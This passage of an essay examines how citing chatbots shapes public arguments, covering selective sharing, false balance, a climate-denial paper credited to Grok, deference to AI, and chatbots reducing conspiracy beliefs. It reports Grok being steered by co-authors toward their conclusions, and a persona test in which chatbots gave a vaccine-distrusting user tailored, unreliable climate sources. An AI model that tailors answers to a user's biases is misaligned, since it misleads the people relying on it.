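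Ceccarelli's definition gives dissenters some protection because a consensus among specialists meets only one of its two conditions. The other condition concerns what the promoters are doing, which requires separate evidence. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) describes two kinds of such evidence. The more common kind is a leaked planning document in which promoters discuss controversy as a tactic, like the Brown & Williamson proposal. The less common kind is inconsistent statements by promoters, which suggest that they bring up scientific uncertainty when it is useful and not because they believe in it.

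Such documents may take decades to surface, if they ever do. Until then, how people behave is weaker but usable evidence. A scientist with a real disagreement will normally take it to the specialists best able to refute it, describe the methods fully enough for them to try, and be able to say what result would settle the matter. A campaign can skip the specialists and call for more research whatever the research finds. Their conduct doesn't show who is right about the science. Since an honest scientist like Hueper can end up serving a campaign, the label should apply to the campaign, not to every scientist whose work it uses.

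Two strangers who quote chatbots at each other may leave an audience with the same false impression that a campaign would, because a biased selection of honest evidence can mislead people whether or not anyone intends it to.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model of selective sharing, the tactic of publicising real studies by independent scientists, but only those that support one's own side. The scientists in the model compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works somewhat more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is somewhat better or somewhat worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it on a fixed number of patients and tells some or all of the others the result. They all then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model also contains policy makers, who run no studies and start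 out leaning against B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every result that makes B look worse than A and nothing else.

Suppose B really works 60% of the time and each study has ten patients. The probability that a study shows four successes or fewer is

$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.6^{\,i}\; 0.4^{\,10-i} \approx 0.166$$

or about one in six. If sixty teams each run one honest study, about ten of them will get a result that makes B look worse than A. The propagandist can publicise those ten without telling a single lie.

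Suppose an onlooker knows that B works either 60% or 40% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. Each success multiplies her odds that B is the better treatment by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The ten misleading studies contain about 36 successes and 64 failures. If she sees only those and takes them for a fair sample, she will end up more than 99.99% sure that B is the worse treatment. All sixty studies, with about 360 successes and 240 failures, would make her even surer that B is the better one. If she had read only the misleading ten, she would have to read about fourteen more studies, picked at random, to get back to 50%.

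In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists or when the studies were larger. If the same 600 patients had taken part in six studies of a hundred each, the chance of even one misleading result would have been about one in ten. But adding scientists often made matters worse, because the propagandist got more results to choose from, while a policy maker with time to follow only a few scientists gained nothing from the extra ones.

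Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist, the policy makers' only source, who reported one result for each side in every round. They had in mind the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987. The policy makers still moved toward the truth, but balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than reporting two results picked at random, and in many simulations they moved much more slowly.

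The policy makers in this model do badly partly because, like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, they never suspect that someone has selected the evidence. They can also hear of the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist, and the propagandist had less influence when the researchers prevented this repetition. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't show that selective sharing delayed action on smoking, but theirs does show that the tactic could work even on people who reason carefully about what they see.

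Chatbots make the tactic very easy, since people can keep asking until they get the answer they want. If a chatbot randomly gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, someone who asks twenty times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting it at least once. Onlookers see a genuine screenshot but not the other tries. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if twenty people each ask once and only those who get a surprising answer post it.

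A misleading screenshot is easier to expose than a misleading study, though. Repeating a clinical trial takes months and money, whereas anyone who doubts the screenshot can ask the chatbot the same question five times and will probably get four or five answers that contradict it. Onlookers who don't check can still be misled.

### What disagreement does to an audience

Research on adversarial allegiance explains why hired experts disagree, and other research examines how their disagreement affects jurors. Courts rely on opposing experts to expose bad ones. Psychologists tested this in an experiment, published in 2008, in which mock jurors read versions of a trial transcript. The defence's expert relied on sound research in some versions and flawed research in others. The prosecution's side also varied: it called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who criticised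 the defence expert's methods.

The opposing expert made jurors doubt all the expert testimony, good and bad, rather than helping them notice the flaws. This is known as the skepticism effect. Jurors also returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence's expert deserved the criticism. If people react to chatbots the same way, a correct AI answer will lose credibility as soon as somebody posts a contradictory one, even a poor one.

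But those jurors couldn't look up what the rest of the field thought, as an onlooker with a phone can. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ran a harder test by telling people what the field thought. He used votes on policy statements by a panel of leading American economists. Each of 402 participants saw one statement, with the percentages of the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were divided on two of the four statements and nearly all agreed on the other two. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them he had chosen one from each side.

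The two comments made little difference when the economists were divided. But when the economists agreed, participants who had read the comments perceived considerably less agreement and were less likely to think it sufficient to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to the perceived agreement.

One possible reason is that people are bad at allowing for how an example was chosen. Koehler cites an older experiment in which participants saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They took him as typical even when they knew he had been picked for his unusual cruelty. Koehler's results might also arise because a pair of opposing comments suggests two camps of similar size, or because conflict makes everything feel less certain.

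The effect was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations, in two similar experiments with film reviews. It rose to about 0.6 in a third, which made participants rate each comment and therefore read it properly. Koehler suggests that false balance might do more damage in ordinary life, where a quarrel attracts more attention than a percentage in the background. That seems likely on social media, where many posts contain no percentage.

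Few people have strong feelings about unnamed films or the economics of taxi fares, and Koehler notes that someone with a firm opinion may find it easier to dismiss the expert on the other side. He also didn't test a scientific question. Northwestern University (2022) reports that in a study on climate change, presenting both sides led people to doubt the scientific consensus, and that a statement stressing the consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. So telling people where specialists stand helps, though Koehler's results suggest that it doesn't remove the whole effect.

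Koehler's economists belonged to the group whose agreement he asked about, so a comment from a dissenter was at least some evidence of dissent. A chatbot is not a climate scientist, so onlookers should infer disagreement among climate scientists from two conflicting chatbot answers only if they take those answers as reports of what climate scientists believe. People who already consider chatbots unreliable have no reason to take them that way. The second view is therefore more plausible for people who trust chatbots than for those who have seen them fail.

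### A climate paper with Grok as lead author

On March 21, 2025, the online journal Science of Climate Change published a review that rejected human emissions as the cause of global warming. The review's lead author was Grok 3 beta, and its four human authors included Willie Soon, an astrophysicist known for disputing mainstream climate science.

Cohler, Legates and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, state that Grok wrote the entire manuscript. They also say that when Grok left out recent papers by Soon and by Hermann Harde, who was the journal's editor-in-chief, they pointed out the omission and Grok revised its assessment. They corrected numerous errors in Grok's references, but still called the finished text "Grok 3's true belief at this point in time".

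Promoters of the paper did not mention how Grok had been steered. In *The Climate Scam is Over*, Malone (2025) called the paper a "ground-breaking study" that used AI to debunk the climate crisis, and predicted that such reviews would soon be standard in science. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that this post got more than a million views. Another promoter, Blackmon, praised the paper as a "sterile analysis by AI tech", free of funders who dictate conclusions in advance. The main advantage of naming Grok as an author was that it had no funders for critics to point to. Soon's arguments were old, and critics had often pointed to his funding from fossil fuel companies, which the authors say went to his employer.

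Readers could check one of the paper's central arguments without asking a chatbot. Cohler and colleagues calculate that people contribute only about 4% of the carbon that circulates each year, and conclude that this share hardly matters. But by their own figures, people emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and the oceans and land absorb about 8 billion. That leaves 2 billion tonnes to build up in the air every year, however large the natural flows in both directions.

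Some critics made arguments of this kind. Gavin Schmidt, NASA's top climate scientist, told the news agency AFP that the paper's case for the sun's influence depended on one outlying reconstruction of past sunlight, which later work had discredited. Critics also quoted Grok. On March 23, its account on X posted: "I didn't write the paper; my name was used without my involvement." It called the paper "scientifically unsound". Jacob included the posts in AFP's fact-check, *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* treated the denial as evidence that Grok was not really the lead author. thinc.blog's *Latest Use of AI* (2025) printed a rebuttal that someone had obtained from Grok with the prompt "refute the paper you wrote".

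These quotations were no better as evidence than the claims they answered. A chatbot replying on X has no memory of other people's conversations with it, so Grok's replies couldn't establish whether it had drafted the paper. Someone had prompted Grok to write the rebuttal, much as the co-authors had asked for revisions in the dialogue that produced the paper's conclusions. The rebuttal did include a good reason, that emissions accumulate, but that reason would have been just as good from anyone else.

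The paper's authors replied in a press release, which Camp Constitution published as *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*. They objected that AFP had quoted an outdated version of Grok, although Black Dot Research had described it as the same version. They also refused to release their prompts, which the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik had noted were missing, arguing that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. The comparison is poor, since a prompt is an instruction written by a person and is closer to a laboratory protocol than to a private thought. According to a note at the end, Grok 3 beta drafted the press release.

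Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*, place the paper in the tradition that Oreskes and Conway described. They worry most about volume, because a chatbot can produce a plausible-looking paper in minutes or hours, while a specialist needs far longer to refute one. Oreskes told AFP that the use of AI was "just the latest ploy" to make an old argument seem new.

Much of Ceccarelli's definition fits. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing the warming. The journal says that it exists to publish work contradicting the UN's climate panel, and it accepted this paper 12 days after submission. But no document like the Brown & Williamson proposal shows that the authors doubt their own conclusions, and Soon was making similar arguments before Grok existed. The claim of neutrality is the strongest reason to call the controversy manufactured, because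 the authors knew how much they had guided Grok.

Someone who followed only the quarrel over Grok saw it quoted both for and against the same paper. They should have concluded that Grok's statements were weak evidence for either side and that the evidence for human-caused warming had not changed. Koehler's results suggest that some readers would instead have concluded that climate scientists agree less than they actually do.

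People can get conflicting answers about the climate without steering a chatbot this deliberately. In a test described by The Nerve, researchers introduced themselves to three chatbots as "April Peters", who trusts scientists and mainstream news, or as "Harry Smith", who distrusts vaccines. All three gave April reasonably reliable information, but Grok and ChatGPT gave Harry very different answers. Grok pointed him to a list of "climate truth-tellers" that included influencers who blame the environmental movement for the Holocaust. If people like April and Harry argued in public and each showed a screenshot, their audience would see chatbots give conflicting answers to a question that climate scientists have settled.

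## Third view: the citation takes the place of the reasoning

On the third view, the main harm of citing AI is that people can repeat an answer without being able to defend it. For example, a chatbot may give someone a sound account of climate change. If an opponent says that the sun explains the warming, they can paste in more of the answer but may have no idea whether it addresses the point. This could happen even if both sides' chatbots were accurate and nobody became more extreme or more doubtful, because two people who only relay answers have stopped reasoning about the question themselves.

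The argument for this view runs:

1. Someone who defers to a chatbot need not know the reasons for what it told them.
2. Someone who doesn't know the reasons can't answer objections to them.
3. So when both sides defer, objections go unanswered.

### Knowing something without knowing why

Long before chatbots, philosophers noticed that people who defer to others often lack the reasons for what they believe, and many philosophers see nothing wrong with this. John Hardwig gave the classic defence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A layperson who believes something on an expert's word has good reason to think the expert has evidence for it, but doesn't have that evidence. Hardwig argued that this can be enough, and that someone who insists on thinking for themselves in such a case is often being less rational. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper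 with 99 authors. None of them could have run the whole experiment or checked every number, so nobody would know the result if knowing it required one person to hold all the reasons.

Those 99 physicists together had the evidence. But a chatbot's answer may be based on a good source or, as with the Kabul story about Newsom's photographs, on nothing, and the person quoting it can't tell which without checking.

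In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig. She argues that the word of a genuine authority should replace your own reasons on a question, whereas most people would count it as one more piece of evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main defence, known as the track-record argument, which says that if someone is more reliable than you, mixing your judgement with theirs risks making you less accurate.

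Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a well-read patient about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions: the 27% where only the doctor is right (0.9 × 0.3) and the 7% where only the patient is right (0.1 × 0.7). A patient who always follows the doctor will be right 90% of the time, but one who overrules the doctor in a random half of their disagreements will be right 80% of the time.

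Jennifer Lackey replies that people should weigh an expert's word together with their own reasons, as they would an adviser's. Someone who has set their own reasons aside has little left to help them notice when an authority is badly wrong. Lange recounts Lackey's worry about people in corrupt communities, who have learned to trust the wrong authorities and would never discover their mistake.

Weighing both opinions also need not reduce accuracy. When the doctor and the patient agree, they are right about 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the doctor is right about 79% of the time (27 cases in 34). A patient who weighs both opinions correctly will still side with the doctor every time, but she will know which answers are less certain. She can also give the doctor her own reasons, which may be decisive if she has an allergy that isn't in her notes.

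Lackey's position also suits argument better, because people who keep their own reasons have something to exchange besides the names of their authorities. But Zagzebski asks people only to stop basing the belief on the arguments they have heard, not to forget them. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who defer learn the reasons in practice.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen points out that a layperson can test some experts by results, since an engineer's bridges either stand or fall, but that on moral and artistic questions it may take good judgement to recognise good judgement. People who start with poor judgement would then choose poor advisers, and their judgement would get worse. A chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same confident prose. Someone who has watched it fix a spreadsheet may trust it about immigration, where they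 can't test its answers by results.

### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

These philosophers had human experts in mind. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange draws on, defines an authority by its function, as a source better placed than oneself to provide reliable knowledge. An AI system could meet that definition without having any beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that nothing can be an authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

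Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine raise a different objection in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They hold that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems lack it, however accurate their predictions. But they think a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

Reliability probably matters most when people decide what to believe. They sensibly believe thermometers, which understand nothing and can't be held accountable. In an argument, an opponent also needs someone who can explain the claim and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. A person who quotes a chatbot can do both if they understand the quote.

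Lange sides with Lackey and treats an AI system's answer as one reason among others. He would have users withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

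Under the condition about disagreement, if the two sides cite chatbots that are about equally reliable, neither person should simply go on deferring, and both have to look at the reasons. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. The closest are narrow systems, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical testing. A general chatbot asked about a political quarrel falls far short of that standard.

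### What people do with an answer in front of them

People defer far more readily than Lange would allow. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish offloading, or handing over a narrow task such as arithmetic, from "cognitive surrender", or adopting a machine's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They tested for surrender with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

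In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven such puzzles. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points overall, or about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chat, assuming the chatbot made no difference to the rest.

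People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The same numbers can also be used to defend deference. If people had behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average score. Hardwig could reasonably say that these people were right to defer. But someone who adopts a correct answer without working through it may still be unable to explain it, and the third view is more about that than about accuracy.

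*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines a different part of reasoning, the decision whether one knows enough to answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and always let them decline to answer. They chose the questions and the AI model so that its advice would almost always be wrong.

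In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the second, which used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third also measured confidence. Without payment for accuracy, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The researchers then offered 10 cents for each right answer, charged 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded people of this before every question. People with AI still declined only 8% of the time, against 41% without it.

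Participants could not have reasoned their way to the answer to a film question, so this is evidence about their willingness to commit to an answer. Some may also have trusted the advice because, in their experience, chatbots had usually been right. But admitting ignorance is useful in a dispute because it gives the other person a chance to explain. If both people have an answer on their phones, perhaps neither will say "I don't know".

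### Defending a view

Testing whether people can defend what they learned from a chatbot requires looking at the reasons they give. Melumad and Yun did this in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. They argue that people learn less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from a web search, even when the core facts are the same, because the summary spares them the work of finding and combining sources. Chatbot users then wrote shallower advice, which other people were less likely to adopt.

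Research on students also supports this view. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that language models reduced students' mental effort compared with search engines, but also reduced the depth of their inquiry. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for maths spent less time on problems and retained less knowledge. It attributes the lower retention to surrender, since calculators had saved time without the same loss.

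The experiment closest to an ordinary dispute found no such harm. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, with a chatbot or a search engine. Participants listed arguments on both sides and explained their own position before and after the research. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users added 2.58. The quality of their reasoning, rated from 0 to 4, was also similar, at 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users.

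Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Within its margin of error, chatbot users could be about 0.4 arguments behind or 0.8 ahead. The topics were also familiar, so many participants probably knew the main arguments already, and Melumad and Yun's results may apply better to unfamiliar subjects. Participants were also told to research the question, unlike someone in the middle of a quarrel. Both studies compared chatbots with a search engine, and in both, people gave their reasons without an opponent to challenge them.

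*Ronaldo's a poser!* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that having an opponent changes things. In the study, 39 football fans argued about whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better player. In each of 13 sessions, one supporter of each player argued on a small online forum, and then a third fan joined them. Everyone could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, but no other outside source.

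Objections did get replies. One Messi supporter pasted in an opponent's post and asked ChatGPT for an opinion "to counter the opinion below". The opponent's post called Ronaldo the greatest footballer in history for his "unmatched versatility". The reply called Messi the greatest for his "unparalleled skill", and answered a list of Ronaldo's achievements with a list of Messi's. Someone who lacks reasons of their own can therefore still answer an objection, because the chatbot can write the answer too, and the person who posts it needn't understand either the objection or the reply.

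Participants also chose evidence selectively. One asked ChatGPT about both the Spanish league and the Champions League, but posted only the Champions League totals, which were 140 goals in 183 appearances for Ronaldo and 129 in 163 for Messi. The participant concluded from these that Ronaldo was better, although Messi scored slightly more goals per game by the same figures. Hasty generalisation was the most common fallacy in the posts, but the experiment had no group without ChatGPT, so participants might have generalised just as hastily without it.

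Few of these people deferred to ChatGPT. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own opinion. Most of the statistics in their posts came from ChatGPT, while the examples and personal observations tended to be their own. One fan defended Messi's conduct in Hong Kong by describing a training session he had attended. This is a serious problem for the third view, because partisans who use a chatbot to find support haven't surrendered their judgement. People seem more likely to do that when they have no strong view to begin with, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

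Some participants gave up on ChatGPT when the third fan arrived, because they couldn't prompt it fast enough to keep up with the conversation. One went back to writing his own answers and used it only for formatting and grammar.

### Why Grok's posts get fewer replies

If citing a chatbot cuts arguments short, public threads might show it. *@GrokSet* covers 182,707 threads on X from March to early October 2025. It compares Grok's posts with human posts in the same conversation, leaving out the posts that started the threads. Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies.

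Few replies to Grok could mean that it had settled the argument, or that people weren't interested. The researchers suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity give people little reason to engage with it. Mei and colleagues found that few people see most of Grok's replies, and that users typically call on it hours after a thread begins. Someone may also ignore Grok's answer and reply to the person they are arguing with. The figure counts replies to individual posts, so it would fall even if the argument continued.

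Likes fell by only 8.3%, and other users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often than human posts (0.68 times per post versus 0.55), so some of the discussion may have moved elsewhere. A better test would compare how long two people keep replying to each other in similar threads with and without Grok. *@GrokSet* can't be used for that comparison, because the researchers found its threads by searching for Grok's replies.

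### Asking for the reasons

Defenders of AI-sourced claims can accept most of this and still have a good reply. Nearly all knowledge rests on deference, as Hardwig argued, and people have always quoted professors whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce. A professor quoted at dinner isn't there to explain, but anyone at the table can ask a chatbot for its reasons, raise an objection and ask for the other side's case.

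Chatbots can add reasons to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot designed to introduce new arguments. In one of its studies, groups where the bot was openly labelled as an AI moderator produced 8% more variety in their arguments. That bot addressed the whole group, whereas a chatbot that one person consults in private may supply arguments for only one side.

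An AI's reasons are not much use unless someone tests them. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with explanations, and people still usually followed them. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared people who saw no AI reasoning with people who saw a brief or longer version. Seeing the reasoning raised trust, but it also crowded out knowledge that people had and the AI lacked. This is one of the situations in which Lange would have people hold back.

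Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) raises a related worry, that human experts who must justify themselves to the public may offer reasons the public will accept instead of the ones they actually rely on. A chatbot's explanation may likewise have little to do with how it arrived at its answer. This matters a great deal if the explanation serves only to make the answer sound trustworthy, but less if the listener can check the explanation, because the quality of a reason doesn't depend on who gives it.

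Some people do question a chatbot's answer. One user in *@GrokSet* asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a preservative used in some vaccines. Grok cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and mentioned a possible interaction with methylmercury. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and then whether the CDC is reliable, which is one of Walton's questions applied to Grok's source.

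It is unclear how common this is. Yu and colleagues' chatbot users sent about three prompts each, but they were doing research for a study. Threads in *@GrokSet* were most often three turns long, which is enough for a post, a request and Grok's answer, but not a follow-up. Several of the football fans did return to ChatGPT repeatedly, mostly to make its replies more aggressive.

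## Fourth view: a machine both sides consult brings them closer

The fourth view is that a chatbot can narrow disagreements that two people can't narrow on their own. Both consult it and get much the same facts, and their opinions move closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams made a version of this argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his central claim that social media took influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

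Optimists argue that a chatbot is patient, has facts to hand and does not belong to the other camp. Patience matters because people who have answered the same objection several times get irritable, and an insult gives the other person an excuse to stop listening. Facts matter because believers often know their subject. Someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center may have spent years reading about the melting point of steel, while the sceptical brother-in-law they are arguing with has not. A chatbot can answer the exact point about steel. It is also easier to concede a point to a chatbot, because nobody else needs to know and it doesn't mean losing to an opponent, perhaps in front of friends.

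In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls chatbots a "converging" medium, like American network television news in the 1960s, because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. His example is a dispute on X over a video of an immigration agent fatally shooting Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok replied that she had not. Many conservatives in the thread did not want to hear this. Matthews reports that other companies' models gave similar answers.

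Williams adds a commercial reason to expect this to last. Companies that sell expert-level answers risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if their chatbots spread dangerous or false claims. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply that a free product funded by advertising makes its money by capturing users' attention.

### Which advantage does the work

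The best evidence for the fourth view starts with two experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, but these conversations had large effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations.

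To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

| What participants got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Warning that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
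| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The chatbot persuaded people mainly with facts. Without them, it turned to stories and appeals to feeling, and lost about two thirds of its effect. Patience mattered much less, since a single message was about 79% as effective as a full conversation. Apparent neutrality also seems to have mattered little. People changed their minds about as much when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and those with low trust in AI still moved by more than 10 points. In a 2025 experiment that Costello and colleagues cite, participants who thought they were talking to a human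 expert moved about as far as those who knew they were talking to an AI.

The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, though, so the warning about persuasion may have reduced the chatbot's effect by up to half. The chatbot without facts also lacked sources and logical arguments, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

Costello and colleagues suggest that if facts are mainly what persuades people, a person with the same facts might do nearly as well as a chatbot. That would be good news for someone who brings a chatbot's answer to an argument. But the participants who debated did so alone with a chatbot, with no rival to lose to and no audience.

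The effects also leave people some way from agreeing. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still 65.9. Of those who had leaned toward the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. Everyone in the sample believed a conspiracy theory, so the experiment did not measure the distance between two sides. If a sceptic stayed at 20 while a believer fell from 80 to 66, the gap would shrink from 60 points to 46.

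### Fresh events and fading effects

Most famous conspiracy theories are old enough that a chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals, but online arguments are often about something that happened this week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the chatbot lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about something else. Reading a list of the known facts lowered it by about 1 point.

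So facts seem to persuade mainly when they answer the reasons a particular person has given, which a single message can do but a general list can't. The Trump experiment also suggests that a chatbot can persuade people with few facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence or asked what would change their minds.

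It is less clear how long such changes last. The effect in the 2024 experiments lasted at least two months. The study of the two shootings instead tested whether people would become less suspicious of the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on his property. People who had discussed the first attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After a mass shooting at a Michigan church, however, people who had discussed Kirk's death with the chatbot were just as inclined to suspect a conspiracy as those who hadn't, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

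### A chatbot with the other side's politics

Those chatbots had no declared politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots that did, telling one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. They limited each to news outlets that matched its politics, such as The Guardian for the left-leaning chatbot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. Participants then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again.

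Participants' trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed it as true, and fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it as false. Most participants noticed the chatbots' politics, but this made little difference. The only exception was that true headlines that didn't suit a participant's own politics gained less trust when the chatbot seemed politically distant than when it seemed moderate.

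This is good evidence that people will accept a correction from the other side's chatbot, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasted. It is weaker evidence about what happens when two politically opposed chatbots disagree. He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite fact-checking organisations where possible, and each was right about 80% to 91% of the time, so the two must usually have given the same verdict.

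Wrong verdicts also affected trust. When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by an average of 0.96 points, slightly more than it rose after a correct verdict. By those averages, a chatbot that got fewer than half of the true headlines right would have lowered overall trust in them.

In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use. About 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People were willing to learn from the other side's chatbot when the researchers assigned it, but most did not choose it.

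Because a chatbot is not a party to the argument, citing one may also protect the user from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that disputed false claims about subjects such as vaccines and elections. Half were in the user's own words, and half called on Grok or quoted it. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 replies in the user's own words (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the 50 that used Grok had.

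Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the two groups differed in more than their use of Grok. Caramancion counted asking Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, and a question provokes people less than a contradiction does. He counted attacks on the user but not abuse aimed at Grok. Every correction in the sample had at least one reply, but when a user had tagged Grok, that reply may have been Grok's own. Caramancion also did not record whether anyone changed their mind.

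### Simulated partisans

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, makes a broader claim for the fourth view. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), he reported that all the major chatbots he tested nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims that vaccines cause autism or that elections are rigged.

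No human users took part. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half of these had no political background, and half had a persona based on a real American's beliefs. Burn-Murdoch used polling data on which party's supporters prefer which chatbot to match the simulated users to chatbots. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the last step, a weighted average of the user's opinion and the chatbot's:

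$$x_{\text{after}} = 0.8\,x_{\text{before}} + 0.2\,c$$

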